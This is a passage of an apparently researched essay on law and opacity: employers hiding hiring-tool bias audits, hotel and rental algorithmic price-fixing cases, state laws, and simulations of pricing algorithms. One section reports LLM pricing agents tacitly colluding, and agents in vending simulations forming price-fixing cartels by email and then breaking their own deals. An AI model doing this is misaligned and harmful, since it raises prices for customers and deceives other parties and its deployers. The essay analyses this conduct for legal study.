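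For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audit reports and notices as if they were applying for jobs. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 reports (about 5 percent) and 12 notices (about 4 percent).

These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit or notice might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email, or put its audit on a page that the students missed. It may also have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, which is easy to do because coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's score. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said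 the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit or notice breaks the law.

There is some evidence for the remaining explanation, that an employer did the audit and hid it. In a companion study, several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them. Auditors also said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports did. Wright and colleagues say their data can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but the pattern is consistent with that. Employers also have a financial incentive to withhold them, since Wright and colleagues calculate a maximum fine of $547,500 a year for ignoring the law and note that a discrimination suit can cost much more.

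A larger collection confirms how little employers have published. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and by November 2024 had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies appeared in them. Some employers or auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it harder to show later what a company knew and when.

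Weak enforcement is part of the reason. The New York State Comptroller examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had published audits, so the comparison doesn't show how many other companies were hiding an audit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints. Employers may face more pressure now.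 WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under a new commissioner.

The New York evidence points more to concealment than to ignorance, because an employer that buys an audit and hides it knows the result. The evidence is also only loosely connected to intent. Hiding an audit mainly protects an employer by making disparate-impact claims less likely, and the employer's state of mind is irrelevant to those claims.

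### Whether companies choose opaque models for legal protection

None of these studies contains a company document or court finding showing that a firm chose an inscrutable model to avoid liability. Such a choice would be hard to detect from responses to the New York law, which covers simple statistical tools as well as neural networks and gives employers no reason to prefer either. Most employers also lease their tools from vendors, so any opacity may be the vendor's decision. The clearest response to the law that Wright and colleagues recorded came from a company that told them it had instead stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs.

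The lack of documents is only weak evidence that the practice is rare. A manager who wants deniability has good reason not to put that in writing, and legal privilege may protect whatever is written. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside counsel conduct a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits. Such a review is lawful and may well lead employers to fix problems, but it can also keep the findings from claimants.

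Given the incentives and the way people behave in experiments, at least one company has probably chosen an opaque model partly for legal protection. It is unknown whether this is common, and this evidence does not confirm Diamantis's claim about rapid automation. Better evidence will probably have to come from a lawsuit that reaches discovery.

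## Shared pricing software and proof of an agreement

Customers who suspect that competing hotels fix prices through shared software usually can't see how the software works, because the vendor keeps that secret. If a court requires them to explain it before discovery, their suit fails and the secrecy protects the hotels. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to impose that requirement in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* and revived a suit by hotel guests in Atlantic City. Less than a year earlier, another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a suit over the same vendor's software in Las Vegas.

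### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that two or more parties made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. The agreement doesn't have to be written or spoken. The Third Circuit looks for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme".

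Judges test most agreements under the rule of reason, which means studying the market and weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. But an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, so once the plaintiffs prove it, the defendants can't argue that it did no harm.

Parallel prices alone do not prove an agreement. If two neighboring hotels raise their rates from $150 to $170 before a large convention, each may simply expect more guests. Even if one raised its rate because it saw the other do so, neither has broken Section 1. A hotel can hardly avoid seeing its rival's prices, and a court could not sensibly order it to ignore them. Pricing algorithms can sometimes keep prices high by responding to rivals' prices in this way, without shared data or a common vendor, but that is a separate problem.

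A plaintiff without direct evidence therefore has to show parallel conduct together with "plus factors", circumstances that make an agreement a better explanation than independent decisions. The Third Circuit lists three kinds, though it adds that there may be others:

- The defendants had a motive to fix prices.
- They acted in ways that would make no sense for a company in a competitive market.
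- There are signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors exchanging assurances.

Motive and apparent action against self-interest are weaker evidence of an agreement in a market with few sellers. Each seller knows that its rivals will notice a price cut and probably match it, so it may keep its price high without any agreement. Courts therefore want more evidence, which can include an exchange of private information between competitors. Such an exchange can make coordination easier and so support an inference that the companies agreed, though it is not illegal in itself.

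When competitors deal with the same vendor, plaintiffs often allege a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The vendor is the hub, its dealings with each competitor are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. If ten hotels license the same software, their ten contracts with the vendor are spokes. There is a rim only if the hotels have committed to one another, for example if each follows the recommended prices on the understanding that the others will too.

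### How private data allegedly became room rates

The Atlantic City guests are suing several casino-hotels and Cendyn, which owns a set of pricing programs called Rainmaker. They allege that the system works as follows, though no court has found these allegations to be true.

1. Each casino-hotel connects Rainmaker to its own systems and continuously supplies its current room prices and occupancy, including figures that are not public.
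2. The algorithm analyzes this information along with the same kind of private data from competitors and other information about supply and demand.
3. Several times a day, it generates an "optimal" rate for each hotel and uploads it to the hotel's system automatically.
4. A hotel that wants to charge something else needs a special override, intended for "need and extreme circumstances". Cendyn scores each hotel on how often it overrides the recommendations.

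Both sides agree that the hotels have the final say over their prices, but the guests allege that the hotels accepted the software's recommendations 90 percent of the time.

Suppose two casino-hotels both advertise rooms at $150 for a Tuesday night and both are half empty. A manager who can see only the rival's advertised price has to guess whether the rival is about to cut it, and may decide to cut first. An algorithm with vacancy data from both hotels that recommends prices to both could keep them at $150. But better information does not always have this effect. The Third Circuit cites work by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts can make companies more tempted to undercut one another when customers are willing to pay high prices.

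The override scores look rather like a cartel's way of policing its members. Cartels tend to collapse when a member secretly undercuts the others, and a record of overrides could expose the undercutting. The resemblance is weaker if only Cendyn and the hotel being scored can see the score, since a vendor also has ordinary commercial reasons to get customers to use a product they have paid for.

The 90 percent figure is also ambiguous. The plaintiffs in the Las Vegas case took it from Cendyn's marketing, which described how often customers accepted the recommendations, and the record did not contain the acceptance rate for the hotels they had sued. A hotel might also accept 90 percent of its recommendations because they are good. The other 10 percent would be more informative, because a hotel that is competing should sometimes override a recommended price to undercut a rival, particularly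 when it has many empty rooms.

The guests took their price figures from state gaming regulators. They allege that the hotels' combined occupancy fell 8 percent between 2017 and 2019 while room revenue rose about 22 percent. In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 percent more for them, which implies about 19 percent more room revenue. By 2019, average daily rates had allegedly risen by about $15 to $60, depending on the hotel. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, was an exception, with no clear trend in prices and mostly rising occupancy.

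The court found the pattern suspicious because guests who stay at a casino-hotel also gamble there, which gives the hotel an extra reason to fill its rooms. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for keeping rates high as rooms emptied. That seems too strong. Regulators' reports that the court cites put gambling at about 72 percent of the industry's revenue in 2017 but only about 55 percent in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11 to 19 percent. If rooms had become more important to the business, each hotel may have had its own reason to stop selling them cheaply. Higher room rates could also have caused part of that shift, and general inflation accounts for some of the increase in rates by 2022. The guests who sued will have to rule out such explanations later, but at this stage a court takes their factual allegations as true and asks only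 whether an agreement is plausible.

### The Las Vegas ruling

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Carlos Bea (2025) wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel, which did not consider the plaintiffs' most serious accusation, that Las Vegas hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its prices. The trial judge had dismissed that claim for lack of supporting facts, and the plaintiffs, who were hotel guests, abandoned it on appeal. They argued instead that the hotels' separate licenses for the software had together raised prices. They also did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential information to recommend prices to another.

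Without an agreement among the hotels or shared data, Bea saw an ordinary sales contract. Each hotel paid for software under a license that left it free to set its own room rates and use competing products. He compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. All the hotels might then start charging for a later check-out, but they would still have every reason to compete. The guests who sued complained that Cendyn had moved the hotels from filling rooms to maximizing profit. Bea replied that this was not anticompetitive in itself, because companies normally try to maximize profit.

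Being free to reject a recommendation does not by itself protect hotels under the ruling. Bea discussed a 1960 case in which an association of car dealers circulated a price list. No dealer had to charge the listed prices, but the court upheld the association's conviction because the dealers had agreed to use the list as a starting point. Hotels that agreed to follow non-binding software recommendations would be in the same position. Bea also wrote that his analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, and he left open whether a company restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control over its prices.

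The American Antitrust Institute (AAI), an advocacy group, asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* summarizes its objection that the panel had invented a category of agreements exempt from the rule of reason and so removed shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny. This worry is fair for software that uses only public prices, but less convincing for software that pools private data, which the panel expressly set aside. The court declined to rehear the case, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing* (2025) reported, and the Supreme Court refused to review it on April 20, 2026.

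### Suing before seeing the software

The trial judge in the Atlantic City case had followed the Las Vegas trial court and dismissed the suit in September 2024. Holland & Knight (2026) quote her criticism that the guests had gone to "rather extraordinary lengths" to imply that Cendyn's recommendations drew on every hotel's private data, without clearly alleging it. In her view, the complaint never claimed that the hotels' data were "pooled or otherwise commingled". Without an exchange of information through the software, she saw no agreement among the hotels to form the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

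The Third Circuit read the same complaint differently. The guests had alleged that each hotel understood that its recommended rates were based on private data from all of them, and that each knew the others understood this too. The court held that these allegations were enough. It said that demanding more detail about how the algorithm exchanged information was "tantamount to expecting Plaintiffs to explain how Cendyn's proprietary software works" without discovery. The judges made no finding about how the software works.

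This holding removes one of the main advantages of an opaque model, at least in the federal courts of New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, which the Third Circuit covers. The trial judge's approach, which worked much like one of Bathaee's gatekeeping tests, would have let a vendor protect all its customers by keeping its methods secret. The appeals court instead lets plaintiffs proceed with a plausible account of what goes into the software, what comes out and how the companies behaved, though they still have to prove an agreement later.

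The trial judge's concern deserves some weight, though. Lawyers sometimes write vaguely because they have no basis for a clearer accusation, and an innocent hotel might settle to avoid the expense of discovery. The Third Circuit also relied partly on the observation that dynamic pricing algorithms tend to use data from many sources. That is weak evidence about Rainmaker, because such a program could run on one hotel's own records and its rivals' public prices.

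The allegations about what the hotels understood are stronger. They show why opacity may protect the hotels less than it protected Bathaee's imaginary trader, whose model found the unlawful strategy by itself. In the Atlantic City case, the alleged agreement is among people. A hotel manager doesn't need to know how Rainmaker weighs occupancy against demand to understand that competitors also use it and are unlikely to undercut its rates.

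Evidence of that understanding can come from sales pitches, contracts, meetings and emails. The guests, for example, quote a former Cendyn vice president who encouraged hotels to avoid "the infamous 'race to the bottom'" when competition became fierce. They also allege that Cendyn led discussions with industry executives, including some from the defendant hotels, about maximizing revenue while avoiding price wars. A more discreet vendor would leave plaintiffs with less evidence to cite in a complaint. The ruling also doesn't help customers who don't know that the software exists.

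The hotels also argued that they could not have acted in parallel because they adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018. The Third Circuit answered that the relevant conduct was their continued use of it from 2018 onward. The court pointed out that an AI tool can change after a company adopts it, and that collusion may become possible only once enough competitors supply data. This reply is sensible, but it makes the hotels' knowledge more important. A hotel that bought a simple forecasting tool in 2004 could not have committed itself to a scheme that did not yet exist, so the guests will need evidence of what it learned later.

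### Spreadsheets and a "guy named Bob"

The best general argument for the defense is that competitors routinely use the same tools. The International Center for Law & Economics, which filed a brief supporting the casino-hotels, asked whether gas stations break the law if they all put the same pricing formula into an Excel spreadsheet, or whether retailers do if they buy the same market surveys, or manufacturers if they use the same forecasting software. If using the same tool were enough to prove an agreement, competitors that use almost any popular business product could be found to have conspired.

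The Third Circuit accepted that courts should avoid that result but thought the comparison omitted most of the guests' allegations. A gas station's spreadsheet does not receive confidential figures from the station across the road, and the formula's author does not tell both stations what to charge while each is confident that the other will comply.

The court preferred a test that Maureen Ohlhausen proposed in 2017, when she was acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. She asked whether "a guy named Bob" could collect confidential pricing strategies from every company in a market and then tell them all how to price. If Bob can't do it, she reasoned, an algorithm probably can't either. The test is useful because it stops a company from using software to excuse an arrangement that would be illegal with a human intermediary.

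The test doesn't settle every case. If Bob advises each hotel separately and uses only public prices, he looks more like the market research firm in the Las Vegas ruling. If he pools confidential information without telling his clients, the clients have no commitment to one another. To apply the test, a court has to know what information Bob received, what he did with it and what his clients thought he was doing. Lawyers can question a human Bob under oath, but for software they need the code, the data records and testimony from the people who sold it.

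A harder, intermediate case would arise if a vendor trained a single model on old data from all its hotel customers and then ran it separately for each one. No hotel's current occupancy would reach a competitor, but every recommendation would depend partly on what competitors had done in the past. The Atlantic City ruling, which concerns real-time data, does not decide whether that would be lawful.

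### Whether the two rulings conflict

| | Las Vegas (*Gibson*) | Atlantic City (*Cornish-Adebiyi*) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licenses together raised prices | The hotels agreed, through Cendyn, to fix prices |
| Alleged use of rivals' private data | None | Used in every hotel's recommendations |
| Alleged limits on overrides | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn scored overrides |
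| Alleged acceptance rate | 90%, for Cendyn's customers generally | 90%, for customers including the defendants |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Dismissal reversed |

Lawyers disagree about whether the rulings really conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) describes a split in "a nearly identical case". The casino-hotels also called the claims "nearly identical" in August 2025, when they wanted the Third Circuit to follow the Las Vegas ruling, according to Law360's *Cornish-Adebiyi et al v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc. et al*. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) concludes that the rulings are "largely reconcilable" because the two groups of guests alleged different things.

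Arnold & Porter have the better argument about the legal rules. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with one another, and it said that shared confidential data might change its analysis. In the Third Circuit's Atlantic City case, the guests alleged both an agreement among the hotels and shared confidential data. But the judges differ in how suspicious they are of the same behavior. Judge Bea thought a hotel might follow most recommendations because it trusts them or finds them convenient, whereas the Third Circuit panel treated the high acceptance rate as support for an agreement. They differ similarly over the move toward higher rates and lower occupancy.

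Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, expect the casino-hotels to ask the Supreme Court for review. The opposite outcomes over the same vendor make that request attractive, and the Justice Department has supported plaintiffs in such cases under both the Biden and Trump administrations. But the Court generally prefers cases with a developed factual record, and it may want more appeals courts to consider the question first. At the latest known step, the case returned to the trial court, as A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels* (2026) described on September 1.

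In November 2026 two ticket buyers sued Delta, United, American and other airlines in Seattle, where the Ninth Circuit's ruling is binding. Unlike the Las Vegas plaintiffs, they claim that the airlines share proprietary pricing information through a common data hub, according to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*.

### RealPage and the price of apartments

The largest set of cases concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Renters filed suits against it, and in 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee refused to dismiss claims in that litigation. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024.

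In a July 2026 filing against the landlord Willow Bridge, the Justice Department argues that each landlord agreed with RealPage to align its pricing by licensing software that ran on competitors' private data, and that Willow Bridge and the other landlords understood the likely effect. Under this theory, the government doesn't have to prove that landlords made promises to one another. The agreement itself is easier to prove because the license is a written contract, but the government would then have to show that the licenses harmed competition. The Las Vegas guests failed with a similar theory, but they had not alleged any use of competitors' private data.

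RealPage and the government announced a settlement on November 24, 2025. Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ Settles RealPage Case* (2025) explains that RealPage may train its models only on data at least 12 months old and may not give subscribers rental pricing information for any area smaller than a state. LexBlog's *2025 Antitrust Round Up* (2026) adds that RealPage may not market algorithms that use sensitive data about active leases, and that a court-appointed monitor will supervise the company. The settlement includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said in a company statement that "we deny any wrongdoing", and that the decree would confirm the legality of RealPage's past and planned product changes.

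The terms regulate what goes into the model and do not require anyone to explain its outputs. A monitor can check the age of the training data without understanding why the software recommended $1,900 for a particular apartment. A model could still learn from old data how competing landlords tend to behave, but it would learn much less about whether one of them is about to cut rents.

The settlement needs a judge's approval. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the government was still defending it on May 1, 2026, against a group that favors stronger enforcement. A Justice Department filing from July refers to a final judgment "entered" against RealPage, which suggests that the judge has approved the settlement. This is not strong evidence, because the reference comes from a definition in another company's settlement papers.

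Twenty-six landlords also agreed to settle with renters for a total of $141.8 million, and a court gave preliminary approval in November 2025, LexBlog reports. Greystar, one of the larger landlords, settled with renters for $50 million. A judge approved its separate deal with the Justice Department in March (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*). The landlord LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*).

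Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports a July 2026 ruling that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia can still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. They can't recover damages for their residents, because the renters' own settlements bar those claims.

None of this establishes whether the software raised rents, or by how much. Critics say access to confidential data helped landlords charge as much as possible (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*). RealPage insists that its data has historically pushed rents lower (The Real Deal, 2025, *RealPage Settles Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ*). Both could be true at different times, because software that reacts quickly might cut rents faster in a slump and raise them faster in a boom.

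A rise in rents after a landlord adopts the software doesn't prove that the software caused it, because landlords may be more likely to buy it where demand is already growing. Comparing similar buildings in the same city with and without the software would be better, but it could understate the harm if landlords without the software raised their rents because their competitors had. Settlement amounts don't show the size of the harm either, because they also reflect legal costs and each side's estimate of its chances at trial.

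### What happened when a court examined the code

The cases against Yardi, another company that sells rental pricing software, show that inspecting the software can help a defendant. In *Duffy v. Yardi* (2024), a federal judge in Washington State allowed a claim of per se illegal price fixing to proceed on the plaintiffs' allegations. In *Mach v. Yardi*, a California state court looked at evidence and ruled for the defendants without a trial. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* explains that the software did not combine competitors' nonpublic data to suggest prices. LexBlog attributes the result to the source code, which contradicted the plaintiffs' account of the software.

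Yardi won because someone could check what its program did with the data, which is a good answer to the fear that plaintiffs will punish companies merely for using complicated software. A vendor with missing records would have had to rely on its employees' word. A company with a lawful product may be better off in such a case if an expert can inspect it, although inspection costs money and comes only after the suit has survived a motion to dismiss.

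The *Mach* result also depended on the kind of question before the court. An expert cannot tell from source code what a machine-learning system has learned, as Kroll and colleagues warned, but can tell which databases the program reads. That may be enough to determine whether it combines private data from competing landlords. If the vendor trained a model on all the landlords' data before delivering it, the expert would also need the training records.

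### How state laws change what plaintiffs must prove

California and New York have made shared pricing software easier to challenge, in different ways. In 2025, California's AB 325 amended the state's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* explains that plaintiffs now need only make plausible allegations of a conspiracy and no longer have to allege facts that exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. The firm's lawyers consider this an easier standard than the one for federal conspiracy claims.

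The change matters most for a complaint like the one in Atlantic City, where the casino-hotels' main explanation was that each had separately chosen a useful product. Under AB 325, that explanation alone should not end a suit before discovery if a conspiracy is also plausible. The plaintiffs would still have to prove the conspiracy later, so a company that acted alone keeps its defense.

New York's law applies only to housing but goes further. Since December 15, 2025, it has prohibited landlords from setting rents or lease terms with algorithms that analyze current or historical information from multiple landlords. Under the law as Morrison Foerster describes it, the central issue is what the software analyzes and whether the landlord used it to set rents. A renter would have much less need to show a meeting of minds among landlords, which is the hardest fact to prove when the software is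 secret. She would still need access to the software or its records to learn which data it used.

Neither state's law distinguishes between public and nonpublic data. A vendor that wins a federal case by showing that it never combined confidential information might therefore get less help from the same evidence under these laws. A New York landlord would also have a harder time relying on the age of the data, because the state's ban covers historical information, while the federal settlement lets RealPage train on data more than a year old.

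That breadth makes the New York law easier to enforce, but it may also prohibit software that only summarizes advertised rents. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violates its rights to free speech and due process. Its request for an order blocking enforcement was still pending in early January, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026).

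## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without an agreement

The hotels and landlords in these cases shared a vendor, so their customers could at least look for an agreement that ran through it. But two hotels could buy different pricing programs from different vendors, exchange no data and never speak. Each program can see the other hotel's advertised rates and tries to earn as much as possible. If a program learns that the other hotel soon responds to every price cut with one of its own, it may stop cutting, and both hotels will stay expensive. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another, without an agreement.

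US antitrust law tolerates tacit collusion, partly because people are not very good at it. In early laboratory experiments, tacit collusion was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four, although later experiments gave less clear results. Algorithms may be better at it, but most of the evidence comes from simulations.

### How two algorithms learn to stop competing

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing algorithms in a simulated market and let them play until their behavior settled. Each firm sells one product that costs 1 to make. In every period both firms choose a price at the same moment from a menu of 15. Most customers prefer the cheaper product, some prefer one of the two anyway, and some buy neither. Firm 1's share of the customers is

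q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

If each firm chose its most profitable price given the other's current price, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive benchmark. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 for each product.

The algorithms use Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each one keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the firms might have charged in the last period (225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge now. Each of the 3,375 cells holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. After every period the algorithm updates the cell it has just used:

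new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. Calvano and colleagues mostly use α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Suppose a cell holds 6.00, the firm earns 0.32, and the highest value in the row the firm reaches next is 6.40. The cell's new value is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 0.95 × 6.40) = 6.06.

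Because of the last term, an algorithm can learn not to undercut its rival. A price cut raises profit now, but if the rival then cuts too, the algorithm moves to a row where both firms have charged low prices and every value is lower. Over many repetitions, the updates reduce the value in the cell for the original cut.

To fill in the table, each algorithm has to try prices that look bad. It starts by choosing prices at random, then does so less often over time. With the settings used for most of the results, it still chooses at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about 2 percent of the time after a million.

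Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

The index is (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N), where π is the average profit per firm, π_N is the profit under competition and π_M is the profit under monopoly. It equals 0 under full competition and 1 under perfect collusion. The most common price among pairs that settled on a single shared price was 1.78. At that price, each firm sells to about 41.4 percent of customers and earns 0.78 × 0.414 = 0.323. The competitive profit is 0.223 and the monopoly profit is 0.338, so the index is (0.323 − 0.223) / (0.338 − 0.223), or about 0.87. The average index over all 1,000 pairs was 0.85.

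High prices alone don't show that the algorithms were colluding, since they might have learned badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled, then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price by about 13 percent, from the shared price of 1.78 to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the original cut. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first algorithm's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

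Economists call this response punishment, though it is only a pattern in a table of numbers. When Calvano and colleagues removed the algorithms' memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible, prices fell close to the competitive level. Nobody had told the algorithms to collude or given them a way to communicate, and Calvano and colleagues write that they "leave no trace whatever of concerted action".

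### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) repeated the experiment with GPT-4 instead of Q-learning. They told each agent in plain language to maximize long-run profit. In each period, the agent received its own earlier notes and up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, then set a price. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, with no training beforehand.

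Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking about competitors.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether concern about price wars helped keep prices high. They rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and ran the next period again. This raised prices by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about as much. The test is better evidence of the cause than the agents' own explanations, which may not reflect how they reached a price.

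Real competitors will often use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this in four-firm markets with the cheapest models from four providers. The table shows the results on the profit-gain index. The two GPT figures for Fish and colleagues come from applying the index's formula to the average profits they report.

| Pricing agents | Firms | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|
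| Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | 2 | 0.85 |
| Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | 4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more (Fish and colleagues) | 2 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability (Fish and colleagues) | 2 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Lee) | 4 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Lee) | 4 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash (Lee) | 4 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano (Lee) | 4 | no gain |

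The rows are only roughly comparable because the prompts and the agents' memories differed. GPT-5 nano's result was also bad for customers, who paid even more as its prices drifted above the monopoly level and the firms lost sales. Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Only the market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average market in which every firm used the same model.

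Agents that run whole simulated businesses behave differently because they can write to one another. In a 2026 run of the vending-machine test, the agents could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch's report, writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others accepted. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

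The collusion in those cartels was explicit rather than tacit, because the agents made deals in messages that a plaintiff could read. The dispute would be over whether an agent's promise binds its deployer. The agents studied by Calvano, Fish and Lee pose a harder legal problem because they never made a promise.

### German gas stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to gas stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in pricing behavior of the kind software would cause. Because stations that choose software may differ from those that don't, they used adoption decisions at company headquarters to predict which stations would adopt it.

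In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose at German gas stations after they adopted pricing algorithms, but not at stations with no local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins did not change when only one adopted the software and rose 28 percent when both did. If the software had merely forecast demand better, stations without competitors would probably have benefited too.

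This fits the simulations well, but the researchers could not see the software. Two stations might have used the same vendor, which would make them more like the Atlantic City hotels. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition", which seems about right.

### Objections to the experiments

Q-learning is slow. At one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. No company would wait that long while its software charged random prices. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise much earlier and that firms could train the algorithms in simulation first. Training in simulation only partly solves the problem. When they paired trained algorithms with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, although it recovered in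 less than a tenth of the original time. The objection applies less to language models, because they need no such training.

Some economists doubt that the algorithms are colluding. Lee cites several papers that attribute high prices to too little experimentation or to the design of the learning rule. One of them found that an algorithm may price competitively if it also learns from the profits it would have made at other prices. The forced price cuts are a good answer to this doubt for Calvano and colleagues' own algorithms, but not for every program that ends up charging too much. Customers pay the same high prices whether or not the algorithms are colluding, but a law against punishing rivals' price cuts would apply only to those that are.

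The simulated markets are also far simpler than real ones. Random changes in demand lowered the Q-learning index only to between 0.70 and 0.80. When a competitor entered and left at random, the index fell below 0.60 and undercutting was often profitable. Collusion is therefore less likely in a market that new sellers can easily join, as economists would also expect of human sellers.

Finally, companies might not use such programs at all, particularly if a clever rival could exploit them. Fish and colleagues respond that companies are already adopting AI for pricing. The share of pricing jobs that are AI-related has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. This shows that companies are willing to hand pricing to AI, but not that these tools have learned to collude.

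The evidence makes it likely that learned tacit collusion happens in some real markets, probably those with few sellers and visible prices. How much it costs customers is still unknown.

### Why the deployer needs no excuse

When two pricing programs separately learn to match each other's prices, their owners have not made the agreement that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires. The owners may not even know that the programs are doing this. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, and it answered that it would not. A careful seller could ask the same question, believe the answer, and still end up charging collusive prices.

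Glad, who leads US criminal antitrust enforcement, warned in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, that "the model did it" is no defense. He argued that intent depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. But his main example was two competitors that feed confidential data into the same model, each understanding that the other will rely on the results. He offered no theory for competitors that use separate models and share no data.

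Opacity gives the deployer little extra protection here. Even if a court could read every cell of a Q-learning table, it would learn how one firm's program reacts to prices, and reacting to prices is lawful without an agreement. In the earlier formula, the chance of losing in court is close to zero with either kind of model, so the opaque one saves the company almost nothing. If the law began to prohibit this conduct, a badly designed reform could give companies a new reason to prefer opaque models.

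### Proposals that look for an agreement or a motive

Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke drew the most widely used map of the problem in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017). They distinguish four situations:

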